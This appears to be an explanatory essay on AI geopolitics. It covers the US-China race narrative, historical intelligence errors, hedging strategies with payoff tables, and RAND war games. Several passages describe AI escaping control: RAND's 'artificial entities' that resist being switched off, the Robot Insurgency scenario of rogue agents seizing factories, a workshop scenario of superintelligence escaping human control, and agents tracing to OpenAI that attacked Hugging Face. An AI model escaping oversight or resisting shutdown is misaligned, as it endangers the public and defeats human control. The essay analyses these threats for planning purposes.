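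Canada announced C$2 billion for domestic computing power in 2024 and set up an AI safety institute that November. But in June 2025 Evan Solomon, its first AI minister, said he would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and focus on adoption and economic benefits. Prime Minister Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that Canada was working with other democracies so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". Canadian policy is therefore mostly about dependence on foreign powers and cloud companies, which would be a problem at almost any level of AI capability.

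In 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams to compete for public support to build domestic AI models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. If AI's benefits come from widespread use, such a model could be very valuable, since it would suit local companies and run under Korean law. But the remaining performance gap might outweigh those benefits if a small lead in AI becomes decisive.

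### What can a state do if it can't build superintelligence?

In *Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025), a companion to their work on the three doctrines, Alex Amadori and colleagues consider what would follow if one of these governments accepted the whole forecast. They argue that a middle power's security would depend on a superpower winning the race without a devastating war, keeping control of its AI, and then respecting the middle power's sovereignty although nothing forced it to. A government that gave each of these conditions a 70% chance if the earlier ones were met would put its chance of coming through safely at only about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

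It could try to improve those odds in several ways.

| Option | What it offers if the forecast is right | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stay close to the likely winner | A share of the benefits and perhaps protection | Relies on the winner's goodwill |
| Build a national model | Skilled people who understand the technology | Probably too far behind to affect the outcome |
| Withhold chips, machines or materials | A way to slow the race or demand conditions | The superpowers can retaliate |
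| Press for an agreed halt | Less risk of both war and losing control | Needs the United States and China to agree |
| Fund research on controlling AI | A safer AI, whoever builds it | The winner may ignore the results |

The chip supply chain gives some middle powers more influence over AI than their size suggests. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips use. The Netherlands and South Korea, acting with Japan and Taiwan, could slow AI development everywhere. So far, the Netherlands and Japan have mainly used this power to restrict sales to China at Washington's request. Using it against the United States would be much riskier. South Korea, for example, hosts about 28,500 American troops and borders nuclear-armed North Korea, so it would have more reason to fear losing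 American protection than to fear a distant superintelligence.

Diplomacy is easier. Britain, a middle power, brought American and Chinese officials together at Bletchley to discuss catastrophic risks, and Rendall and colleagues suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing forums on AI safety as a first step. Such meetings could give both superpowers the same evidence about how hard AI is to control, though they can't verify a halt. In the trust dilemma, a leader who knows that the rival also fears losing control has more reason to expect restraint.

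A state can also do safety research without a leading model. Rendall and colleagues expect that if one country learned how to align advanced AI and shared the method, others would probably adopt it, since nobody gains from losing control. Britain's institute launched a £15 million fund for such research in July 2025, with Canada's institute among its partners. That is far less than AI companies spend, and researchers outside those companies often can't study the most capable systems. Safety research also carries the risk described earlier, that making the race safer could make it more tempting. But a middle power that expects the superpowers to race anyway has little to lose by making their AI easier to control.

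## Do interests and past mistakes give reason to distrust the forecasts?

There is little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, though many people in Washington assume it is. American officials have misjudged a rival's technology before, and some of those who raised the alarm stood to gain from it. Many of the people who now warn of a race run AI companies or sell to the Pentagon. Their interests and the earlier mistakes give some reason to doubt that AI will soon surpass people, and more reason to doubt that China is trying to get there first.

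### Japan's Fifth Generation

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented a ten-year plan for a "fifth generation" of computers. The machines would use many processors at once to draw conclusions from stored knowledge, and people would eventually talk to them in ordinary language to get translations or expert advice. The ministry wanted them to perform between 100 million and a billion logical steps a second. Existing machines could perform at most about 100,000.

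The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan could dominate computing, and called for a national effort in response. Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and had helped found two companies that sold them.

In the same year DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy a system to help manage battles. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing research, had already wanted a large programme, but the Japanese plan made it easier to win Congress's support. Fear of Japan also helped American computer companies get a 1984 law that reduced the antitrust risk of joint research.

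Japan spent over $400 million on the project. By 1992 its engineers had built parallel computers that roughly reached the lower end of the speed target, but the machines could not hold a conversation or replace an expert. Cheap general-purpose computers had improved so quickly that few customers had a use for specialized ones. The ministry offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners.

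DARPA spent about $1 billion over ten years on its Strategic Computing Initiative, according to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002). In 1985 the initiative's self-driving vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at little more than walking pace, and DARPA abandoned it a few years later. The initiative advanced parallel computing but did not produce the machine intelligence DARPA had promised.

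People in Washington were alarmed because they took a published plan as a guide to what Japan would soon have. Their mistake is a good reason to be careful with Chinese plans to lead the world in AI by 2030, but a much weaker reason to expect AI progress to stall. In 1983 nobody could show a machine getting steadily better at the promised tasks, whereas testers now measure rapid gains on work that takes skilled people hours. Today's forecasts also rest mostly on American systems, so they would still stand if China's plans turned out to be empty. Today's systems do share one weakness with expert systems, which did well in demonstrations and then failed on cases their designers had not foreseen.

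### The missile gap and the first Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, showing that it had a rocket powerful enough to reach the United States. American intelligence agencies could not see how many of these rockets it was deploying, so they estimated how many its factories could make. In 1958 they thought it could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Soviet leaders encouraged this belief by boasting, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

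Satellite photographs then showed that the gap was in America's favour. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of the existing Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, and even that was too high. Kennedy's administration had already sped up its own missile programmes, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Soviet leaders knew how far behind they were, and in 1962 they put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for the gap.

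Estimates of Soviet missile launchers followed the interests of the services that made them. In June 1961 Air Force intelligence thought the Soviet Union had about 120 launchers, while the Army and the Navy thought it had far fewer. The Air Force wanted money for its own long-range missiles. The Army and the Navy were competing for the same money, so they stood to gain from a low estimate, but theirs was closer to the truth.

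Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. AI companies do have such information about their unreleased models. The comparison works less well for the models on which METR bases its trend, because outsiders have tested them, whereas the missile gap concerned weapons that did not exist. A mistake about AI is harder to correct, however, because satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what the software inside it can do.

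Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans who fear losing to China tend to mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture. The reaction to the Fifth Generation fits the first mistake. The missile gap fits the second, because analysts counted the missiles that Soviet factories could have built.

Officials have also been wrong in the opposite direction. In July 1948 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The CIA repeated the 1953 estimate three weeks after the test, because the analysts who wrote it did not yet know that American aircraft had collected radioactive debris from the explosion.

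The analysts had overestimated the Soviet shortage of uranium and underestimated Soviet spies, who had supplied enough detail for a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Toby Ord's argument that, since secrets leaked even from Los Alamos, rivals would probably stay close behind any leading AI project. A developer that put off safety work until just before it had powerful AI would then have very little time for it.

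A planner can't learn from three famous cases how often such estimates are wrong, or in which direction, because people remember the spectacular mistakes. The cases do show that the size of an error depends on what the analysts could observe. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, finds that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because the differences show which old policies would fail.

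### Who says there is a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who regards the AI race as largely an American construction, has studied the subject since at least 2017. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he compared the rhetoric of the race with what Chinese officials and companies say and do. Amadori and colleagues quote his main finding, that the race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that people in the West increasingly use the story of a race to justify policies that benefit AI companies at other people's expense.

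He does not dismiss the forecast, and thinks it plausible that AI will at some point give whoever is ahead a lasting global advantage. He also worries about leaders who disagree over the stakes, and asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if governments had held very different beliefs about what the bombs could do. So his work is evidence against the race narrative but not against early superintelligence, although people sometimes cite it against both.

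In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues followed this with *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of technology companies and investors as "power brokers". It examines how they had used the China argument since 2017, which policies they wanted, and how they were connected to officials. Yi-Ling Lu, one of the four, describes the results in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

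The study finds that two networks used the same story to argue for nearly opposite policies. Under Biden, researchers, foundations and companies such as Anthropic used it to argue for denying China chips. Under Trump, investors and companies with close ties to the White House used it to argue for selling American technology everywhere and removing regulations. A similar disagreement arose in September 2025 at an event covered by Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), where Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, each took a position that suited their company. Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future", while Su, who accepted some controls, saw an opportunity to spread American technology.

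The argument is also older than the evidence of rapid progress. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data in 2018, he warned that restricting technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The Intercept (2019) reported that Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, wanted an American AI programme modelled on the nuclear arms race. Both men spoke years before ChatGPT was released. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, found people citing the race to oppose antitrust and privacy rules and to argue for more government support. Computer companies made much the same argument against antitrust rules in 1984, about Japan.

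Some of those who made the argument have won large contracts or used it to seek favorable policies. Scale AI, whose head told Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 proposals for the AI Action Plan and cited it in support of every request, including looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz then launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

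Politicians and agencies benefit too. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Lu, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

This kind of research can show who made an argument and what money they received, but not whether they received it because of the argument. Palantir might have won its contracts because its software was good. Lu also discloses that Transformer's main funder is the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation has also funded RAND and CSET, which the study places in the network behind the Biden policy, and once gave $30 million to OpenAI. However, RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) weakens the race narrative by contrasting Washington's talk of a "race to AGI" with Beijing's focus on industrial uses.

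Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using China as the justification. If they are right, proof that China is not racing would remove the companies' best public argument but leave most of the pressure on them to hurry.

### How a race becomes a security matter

Scholars of international relations call one part of this process securitisation. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe how someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as a nation. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim, and the speaker can then take measures that normal politics would not allow.

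The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a partial example. It opens with the race for dominance and uses it to justify faster approval of data centres, fewer regulations and pressure on states that pass strict AI laws. But it mostly promises economic and military benefits and does not claim that the country's survival is at stake. The administration would probably have wanted many of the same measures without competition from China, since it also cut regulation in industries where China was not a concern.

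The audience did not fully accept the argument either. Advertisements for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argued that "we can't let China get the upper hand". On 1 July 2025, three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. That order bypassed the legislature, so it comes closer to an exceptional measure than anything in the plan.

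Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant told her that its first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

Securitisation explains how a claim gains political force, not whether the threat is real. The Soviet bomb was real, for example, and Truman's government treated it as a threat to national survival. People who warn that AI could cause human extinction are also trying to securitise it, and want exceptional measures such as a moratorium. Critics object to these warnings for similar reasons. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that fear of a theoretical machine draws attention and regulation away from the people automated systems already harm.

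### Does an interest make a forecast false?

Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* argues from the industry's interests that the Chinese threat is probably nothing but a "performative manipulation". This does not follow. Flood insurers benefit from fear of floods, but floods still happen. When someone has an interest in a claim, that is a reason to give their word less weight and judge the claim on the other evidence.

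Suppose a planner gives a forecast a 30% chance of being right and then hears someone endorse it. By Bayes' rule, how much the planner should change that estimate depends on how likely the speaker was to endorse the forecast if it were right, compared with if it were wrong. The percentages below are invented, on the assumption that the speaker knows something the planner does not.

| What the planner hears | Chance of hearing it if the forecast is right | If it is wrong | Planner's belief afterwards |
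|---|---|---|---|
| An independent expert endorses the forecast | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| An executive endorses it while raising money | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| An executive endorses it and asks to slow down | 30% | 5% | 72% |

The executive raising money would say almost the same thing in either case, so the planner learns almost nothing and stays near 30%. Lowering the estimate to 5% because of a sales pitch would also be a mistake.

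The last row is the best reply to people who think the forecasts are only marketing. A company that only wanted investors and contracts would have little reason to ask for limits on its own work, as Amodei did in September 2026. But a slowdown can also suit a company that is already ahead. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and that they should keep this lead "as large as possible". His proposal therefore supports the export controls he already wanted, and those controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. If there were a 20% chance that an executive would ask for this kind of slowdown even when the forecast was wrong, the planner's belief would rise only to 39%.

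Sceptics have interests too. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, gains if officials think AGI is far away. Forecasters without a commercial interest can also be wrong, as the expert panels were when they underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks.

### Signs of exaggeration

Asking for the evidence is one way to tell a sincere warning from exaggeration. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Someone who sincerely believed the claim should have been able to say where it came from, and should have withdrawn it if it could not be confirmed.

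Readers can also check whether the proposed remedy follows from the threat. If China were close to a dangerous lead, tighter security at AI companies would be an obvious response, even though it is expensive and slows research. Looser copyright rules would help OpenAI even if China had no AI companies. Advocates who attach the same threat to every request, and never mention a remedy that would burden them, are probably exaggerating.

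People's sacrifices are better evidence of their sincerity than their statements are. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result, though OpenAI later let him keep them. He has since published forecasts with specific dates and revised those dates both later and earlier, which someone who only wanted to frighten people would have little reason to do.

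Leopold Aschenbrenner's motives are harder to judge. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness* he started an investment fund, which by the spring of 2026 reportedly managed over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy companies, chips and data centres. Lu presents this as profiting from the race narrative. A sincere forecaster might do the same, since the fund should lose money if AI disappoints. But its investments can also rise because other people believe the forecast, and he could sell before anyone finds out whether it is true. To judge his sincerity, an outsider would need to know how long he plans to hold the investments and whether he gives his investors the same forecast dates as the public.

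These tests can only show whether people believe their own forecasts, and sincere forecasts can still be wrong. The analysts who expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 had no reason to mislead anyone, but they were wrong about the date. Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year.

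## How can a government plan around a forecast it cannot verify?

A government can't know whether AGI will arrive in 2028, in 2050 or later, but it has to make some decisions before it finds out. It can pick the most likely future and choose the policy that works best in it, or it can choose a policy that works acceptably in several futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

Planning for the most likely future works when it is much more likely than the others. Experts do not even agree on which AI futures are plausible. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security leaders on behalf of OpenAI and concluded that the technology is so uncertain that it allows "radically different, and often incompatible" pictures of future security.

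Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on American strategy, sets out eight possible worlds and warns against basing strategy on only one of them. Three yes-or-no questions can produce eight worlds, for example whether AGI comes soon, whether rivals can copy it, and whether China is racing. If a planner is 60% sure of each answer, and the answers are independent, the most likely world has a probability of only about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so a policy designed for that world has about a 78% chance of facing a different one.

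### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND listed the problems AGI would cause for national security without guessing when it might arrive. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented the list to a Senate subcommittee:

1. Wonder weapons. One state might suddenly gain a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can't launch one in return.
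2. Systemic shifts in power. AGI might change what wins wars, for example by making forces easier to find or by favouring large numbers of weapons over precise ones. Mitre cites Horowitz for the view that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it.
3. Non-experts with weapons of mass destruction. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step to an amateur.
4. Artificial entities with agency. An AGI might escape its developers, act on its own across the internet and resist being switched off.
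5. Instability. States might race or attack because of what they believe AGI will do, even if they are wrong.

In an interview with RAND, Mitre said that a sensible strategy should not focus too much on any one of these problems. A Manhattan Project for AGI makes sense to someone who cares only about getting the wonder weapon first, but it might provoke China into racing and increase instability. It would probably also leave less time to learn how to control an artificial entity. A moratorium would reduce the danger of a rogue AI, and probably of amateurs with weapons too. But if China ignored it, China might get the wonder weapon.

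Mitre suggested using the five problems to check the Pentagon's next defence strategy. They work well as a checklist because they reveal when a plan solves one problem by ignoring another. To decide how much instability to accept for a better chance of getting the wonder weapon first, a government also needs to put some value on the outcomes.

### Racing, hedging or waiting

Suppose a government has three options. It can race to build AGI. It can hedge by funding measures that help whether or not the forecast is right, such as better security and testing, while keeping the ability to speed up. Or it can wait and treat AI like any other technology. The payoffs below are invented.

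| Policy | AGI comes soon | AGI does not come soon | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8 | −3 | 7 |
| Hedge | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Wait | −6 | 4 | 14 |

Regret is how much less a policy yields than the best policy would have yielded in the same future. A government that races when AGI is far away gets −3, but waiting would have given it 4, so its regret is 7. Hedging has the smallest worst-case regret, which makes it attractive to a government that can't agree on how likely each future is.

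If the government has a probability p that AGI will come soon, it can compare the expected values of its options. Racing is worth 11p − 3, hedging 3p + 2, and waiting 4 − 10p. Racing is best only if p is above 62.5%, and waiting only if p is below about 15%. At 40%, racing is worth 1.4, hedging 3.2, and waiting 0.

An official who puts the chance at 20% and a colleague who puts it at 60% should therefore both hedge. They can stop arguing about the date, at least until either estimate changes substantially.

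This conclusion depends on the payoffs, and most of the disagreement is about them. Giving racing an 8 assumes that a lead brings power and that the builders keep control. The next table changes the payoffs for early AGI to fit other views and keeps those for late AGI the same.

| View of early AGI | Race | Hedge | Wait | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 | 5 | −6 | Race above 62.5%, wait below 15%, otherwise hedge |
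| The winner dominates everyone else | 8 | −20 | −20 | Race above 20%, otherwise wait |
| Racing adds a 20% chance of losing control, valued at −20 | 2.4 | 5 | −6 | Hedge above 15%, otherwise wait |
| AI spreads slowly and a lead matters little | 3 | 4 | 1 | Hedge above 40%, otherwise wait |

If coming second is as bad as not competing, hedging is never the best policy, and racing has the smallest worst-case regret, at 7 compared with 28 for the other two policies. But if racing adds a substantial risk of losing control, it is never the best policy, however certain the government is that AGI is near. Two officials who agree on when AGI will arrive can therefore favor opposite policies, and more accurate forecasts would not settle their disagreement.

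The same problem affects arguments from small probabilities. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report for Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments not to prepare. In the original example, waiting is the best policy at 5%. Hedging becomes better only if an unprepared government's loss from early AGI would be more than 33, instead of 6. Cass-Beggs and da Mota would presumably put the loss above 33, since their list of risks includes global tyranny and human extinction. A reader who expects AI to spread slowly would not, and the 5% figure doesn't settle which view is right.

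### Warnings that lead to decisions

With a perfect warning, a government could race if AGI was near and wait otherwise. If the chance of early AGI is 40%, this would be worth 5.6 on average (40% of 8 plus 60% of 4), compared with 3.2 from hedging. But if the warning came so late that racing yielded only 5, the gain over hedging would be halved.

Officials therefore need early, informative signs. At a discussion described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants thought benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to watch for systems that can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or affect military outcomes. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends tracking the inputs to AGI as well as performance.

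An indicator is much more useful if officials have already agreed what to do when it appears. Otherwise each new result starts a fresh argument, and anyone who dislikes the consequences can say that the threshold was wrong. A government might agree on rules like these, which are invented:

- If outside inspectors find that AI does most of the research at a leading company, the government tightens security at all such companies within a month.
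- If a model breaks into a well-defended test network without help, the people who run power grids and hospitals get time to repair their systems before its release.
- If a rival moves large numbers of chips to a few guarded sites, diplomats ask about it before anyone plans sabotage.
- If the length of task that AI can complete stops growing for 18 months, emergency spending ends.

The last rule is easy to forget, but without one like it a hedge can only grow. All four rules call for reversible steps because indicators produce false alarms. Tying an indicator to a missile strike would be reckless. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) also cautions that AGI might not arrive at a distinct, observable moment, so no single indicator is likely to be enough.

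Some preparations take longer than the warning a government is likely to get. If an indicator appears six months before a danger and protecting the data centres takes two years, a government that waits for the indicator is in effect choosing to leave them unprotected when the danger arrives.

### Testing AI directly

Governments don't build the leading AI systems, so they depend on companies to explain them. Mitre wants officials to experiment with the models themselves, on suitable networks and with enough computing power, and to let military operators find out what the models are useful for. Cyber operators, for example, could learn the limits of the best models by using them. The classified hacking tests that the US government ordered in June 2026 and the work of Britain's AI Security Institute are steps towards this, although both rely on companies' cooperation.

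A test can show that a model found a way into a particular network, but not what an untested Chinese model would do or whether breaking into networks would win a war.

In a March 2026 article, Paul Scharre, the executive vice president of CNAS and author of the 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, welcomed the Pentagon leadership's willingness to disrupt a slow bureaucracy but argued that AI assurance has to catch up with adoption (Scharre, 2026). Assurance is the work of showing that a system does what it should in the conditions where people will use it. His recommendation is about military AI in general, not AGI, which makes it a good hedge. Soldiers need software they can trust in every future in the table, and people who know how to test it would be badly needed if AGI came soon.

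In June, Scharre (2026) gave a reason not to plan around a lasting American lead. The United States led for a long time in stealth and precision-guided weapons, but he expects no such advantage in drones and AI, because cheap versions are spreading to smaller states and armed groups. He describes the conflict with Iran as America's first experience of this kind of war. His argument fits Mitre's systemic shifts better than a wonder weapon. But it is about technology that is already cheap, and a superintelligence might be much harder to copy than a drone.

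### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Besides testing AI systems, a government can use war games to examine the people who would have to respond to them. RAND runs a series of two-hour games called Infinite Potential, in which players advise a fictional US president during an AI crisis. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the total in the hundreds.

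*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played cabinet-level officials on the National Security Council. In the first turn, they learned that a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that no one controlled. The agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

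The players found that the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China had attacked, they wanted to mobilise forces to deter it from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. Their main request was therefore for a faster way to find out who or what was behind an attack.

Players also looked for steps worth taking regardless of who was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. By the end they also wanted a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and communications that would still work if an AI had compromised the telephone network. In the two runs where players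 discussed the public's role, they could not agree whether to encourage civilians to destroy machines that might be infected.

The difficulty arose in practice about a year later, when OpenAI was slow to trace a far less harmful attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

The exercise is weak evidence about most other things. It can't show how likely a rogue AI is, because the designers put one in the script. Players were interested in identifying the attacker partly because the designers withheld that information and then asked them what to do. Nobody played China, so the runs can't show whether Beijing would answer a call for help. Players asked for many new capabilities, but they didn't have to pay for them.

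The choice of players also matters. Only 17 of the 50 places in the four runs went to current or former US officials, and in one run nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The funding came from RAND's own income and from donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long funded work on the dangers of AI. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the scenario and give some players the tools that earlier players asked for, such as a way to identify the attacker quickly. This could show whether the tools change what people decide.

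### What players and planners bring with them

Another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, tests the race narrative more directly. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of it in *Infinite Potential*. Players first read intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claimed to have reached AGI already and asked the government for support.

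The players' advice followed from what they thought AGI would do. Those who expected the first state to gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. All of them had the same scenario, so their disagreements were much like the differences between the rows of the payoff table. They agreed that the government needed to be able to check claims like the company's for itself.

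Scenario workshops compare several futures instead of playing through one crisis. On 26 March 2025, CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, brought about 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives together in Ottawa. The organisers varied three things: how fast AI improves by 2030 (five possibilities), whether people can control it (two), and whether the most advanced systems belong to many developers, two or one (three). This gives 30 combinations, of which the workshop considered five:

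- AI stalls near its current level but becomes more reliable.
- AI keeps improving and stops just short of AGI, with no one sure what comes next.
- Two or more developers have superintelligences they can control.
- One developer has a superintelligence it can control.
- Superintelligence escapes human control.

A planner can look for policies that help in more than one of these futures. Stronger defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons help whether AI stalls or approaches AGI. Other policies depend on which future arrives. If AI stalls, Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend encouraging its use as widely as possible. If it approaches AGI, they want governments to consider limits on adoption, because societies that hand too many decisions to machines could become fragile or gradually lose control. A government that promotes adoption now would therefore be wise to decide in advance which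 systems, such as those that launch nuclear missiles, should stay in human hands.

The workshop's main finding was that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. This finding depended heavily on the choice of scenarios. Three of the five involve superintelligence by 2030, because the organisers favoured extreme cases that governments tend to neglect. That is a reasonable way to find gaps in a plan, but the proportion of scenarios involving superintelligence is not an estimate of its probability. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their findings preliminary.

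### When hedging becomes an excuse

The main practical objection to hedging is that it suits officials who would rather not decide. A ministry can commission a study, hold a war game or set up a committee and call the result a hedge. Suppose this costs little but achieves little, so that it yields −5 if AGI comes soon and 3 if it doesn't. Then either racing or waiting does better, whatever the probability that AGI comes soon. The Pentagon's steering committee on AGI, which has no staff or budget of its own, could prove to be a hedge of this kind.

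Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, told ChinaTalk that the national security establishment is content to be "reactive and passive". If a government spends a year studying whether AI can find flaws in its software, an attacker may use AI to find and exploit those flaws before the study is finished.

To hedge against a forecast, a government has to change something before it knows whether the forecast is right. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, listed measures of this kind in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, after employees of AI companies called for governments to "pace" AI development. They think there is good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They are less sure how much this automation will speed up AI development or how dangerous it will be, but think some preparation is justified anyway.

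A government's best options are measures that would be useful even if the forecast were wrong. For *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-designed virus that escapes and causes a pandemic. The participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural pandemic. Frelinger and Mueller recommend making America's AI industry more resilient, which would also protect it from ordinary hackers and power cuts.

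Other hedges are cheap but could provoke a rival. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first, and hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Both could be valuable if AGI comes soon. But if Beijing learned of the exercise, it might conclude that Washington was planning a preventive attack, and respond by protecting or speeding up its own work.
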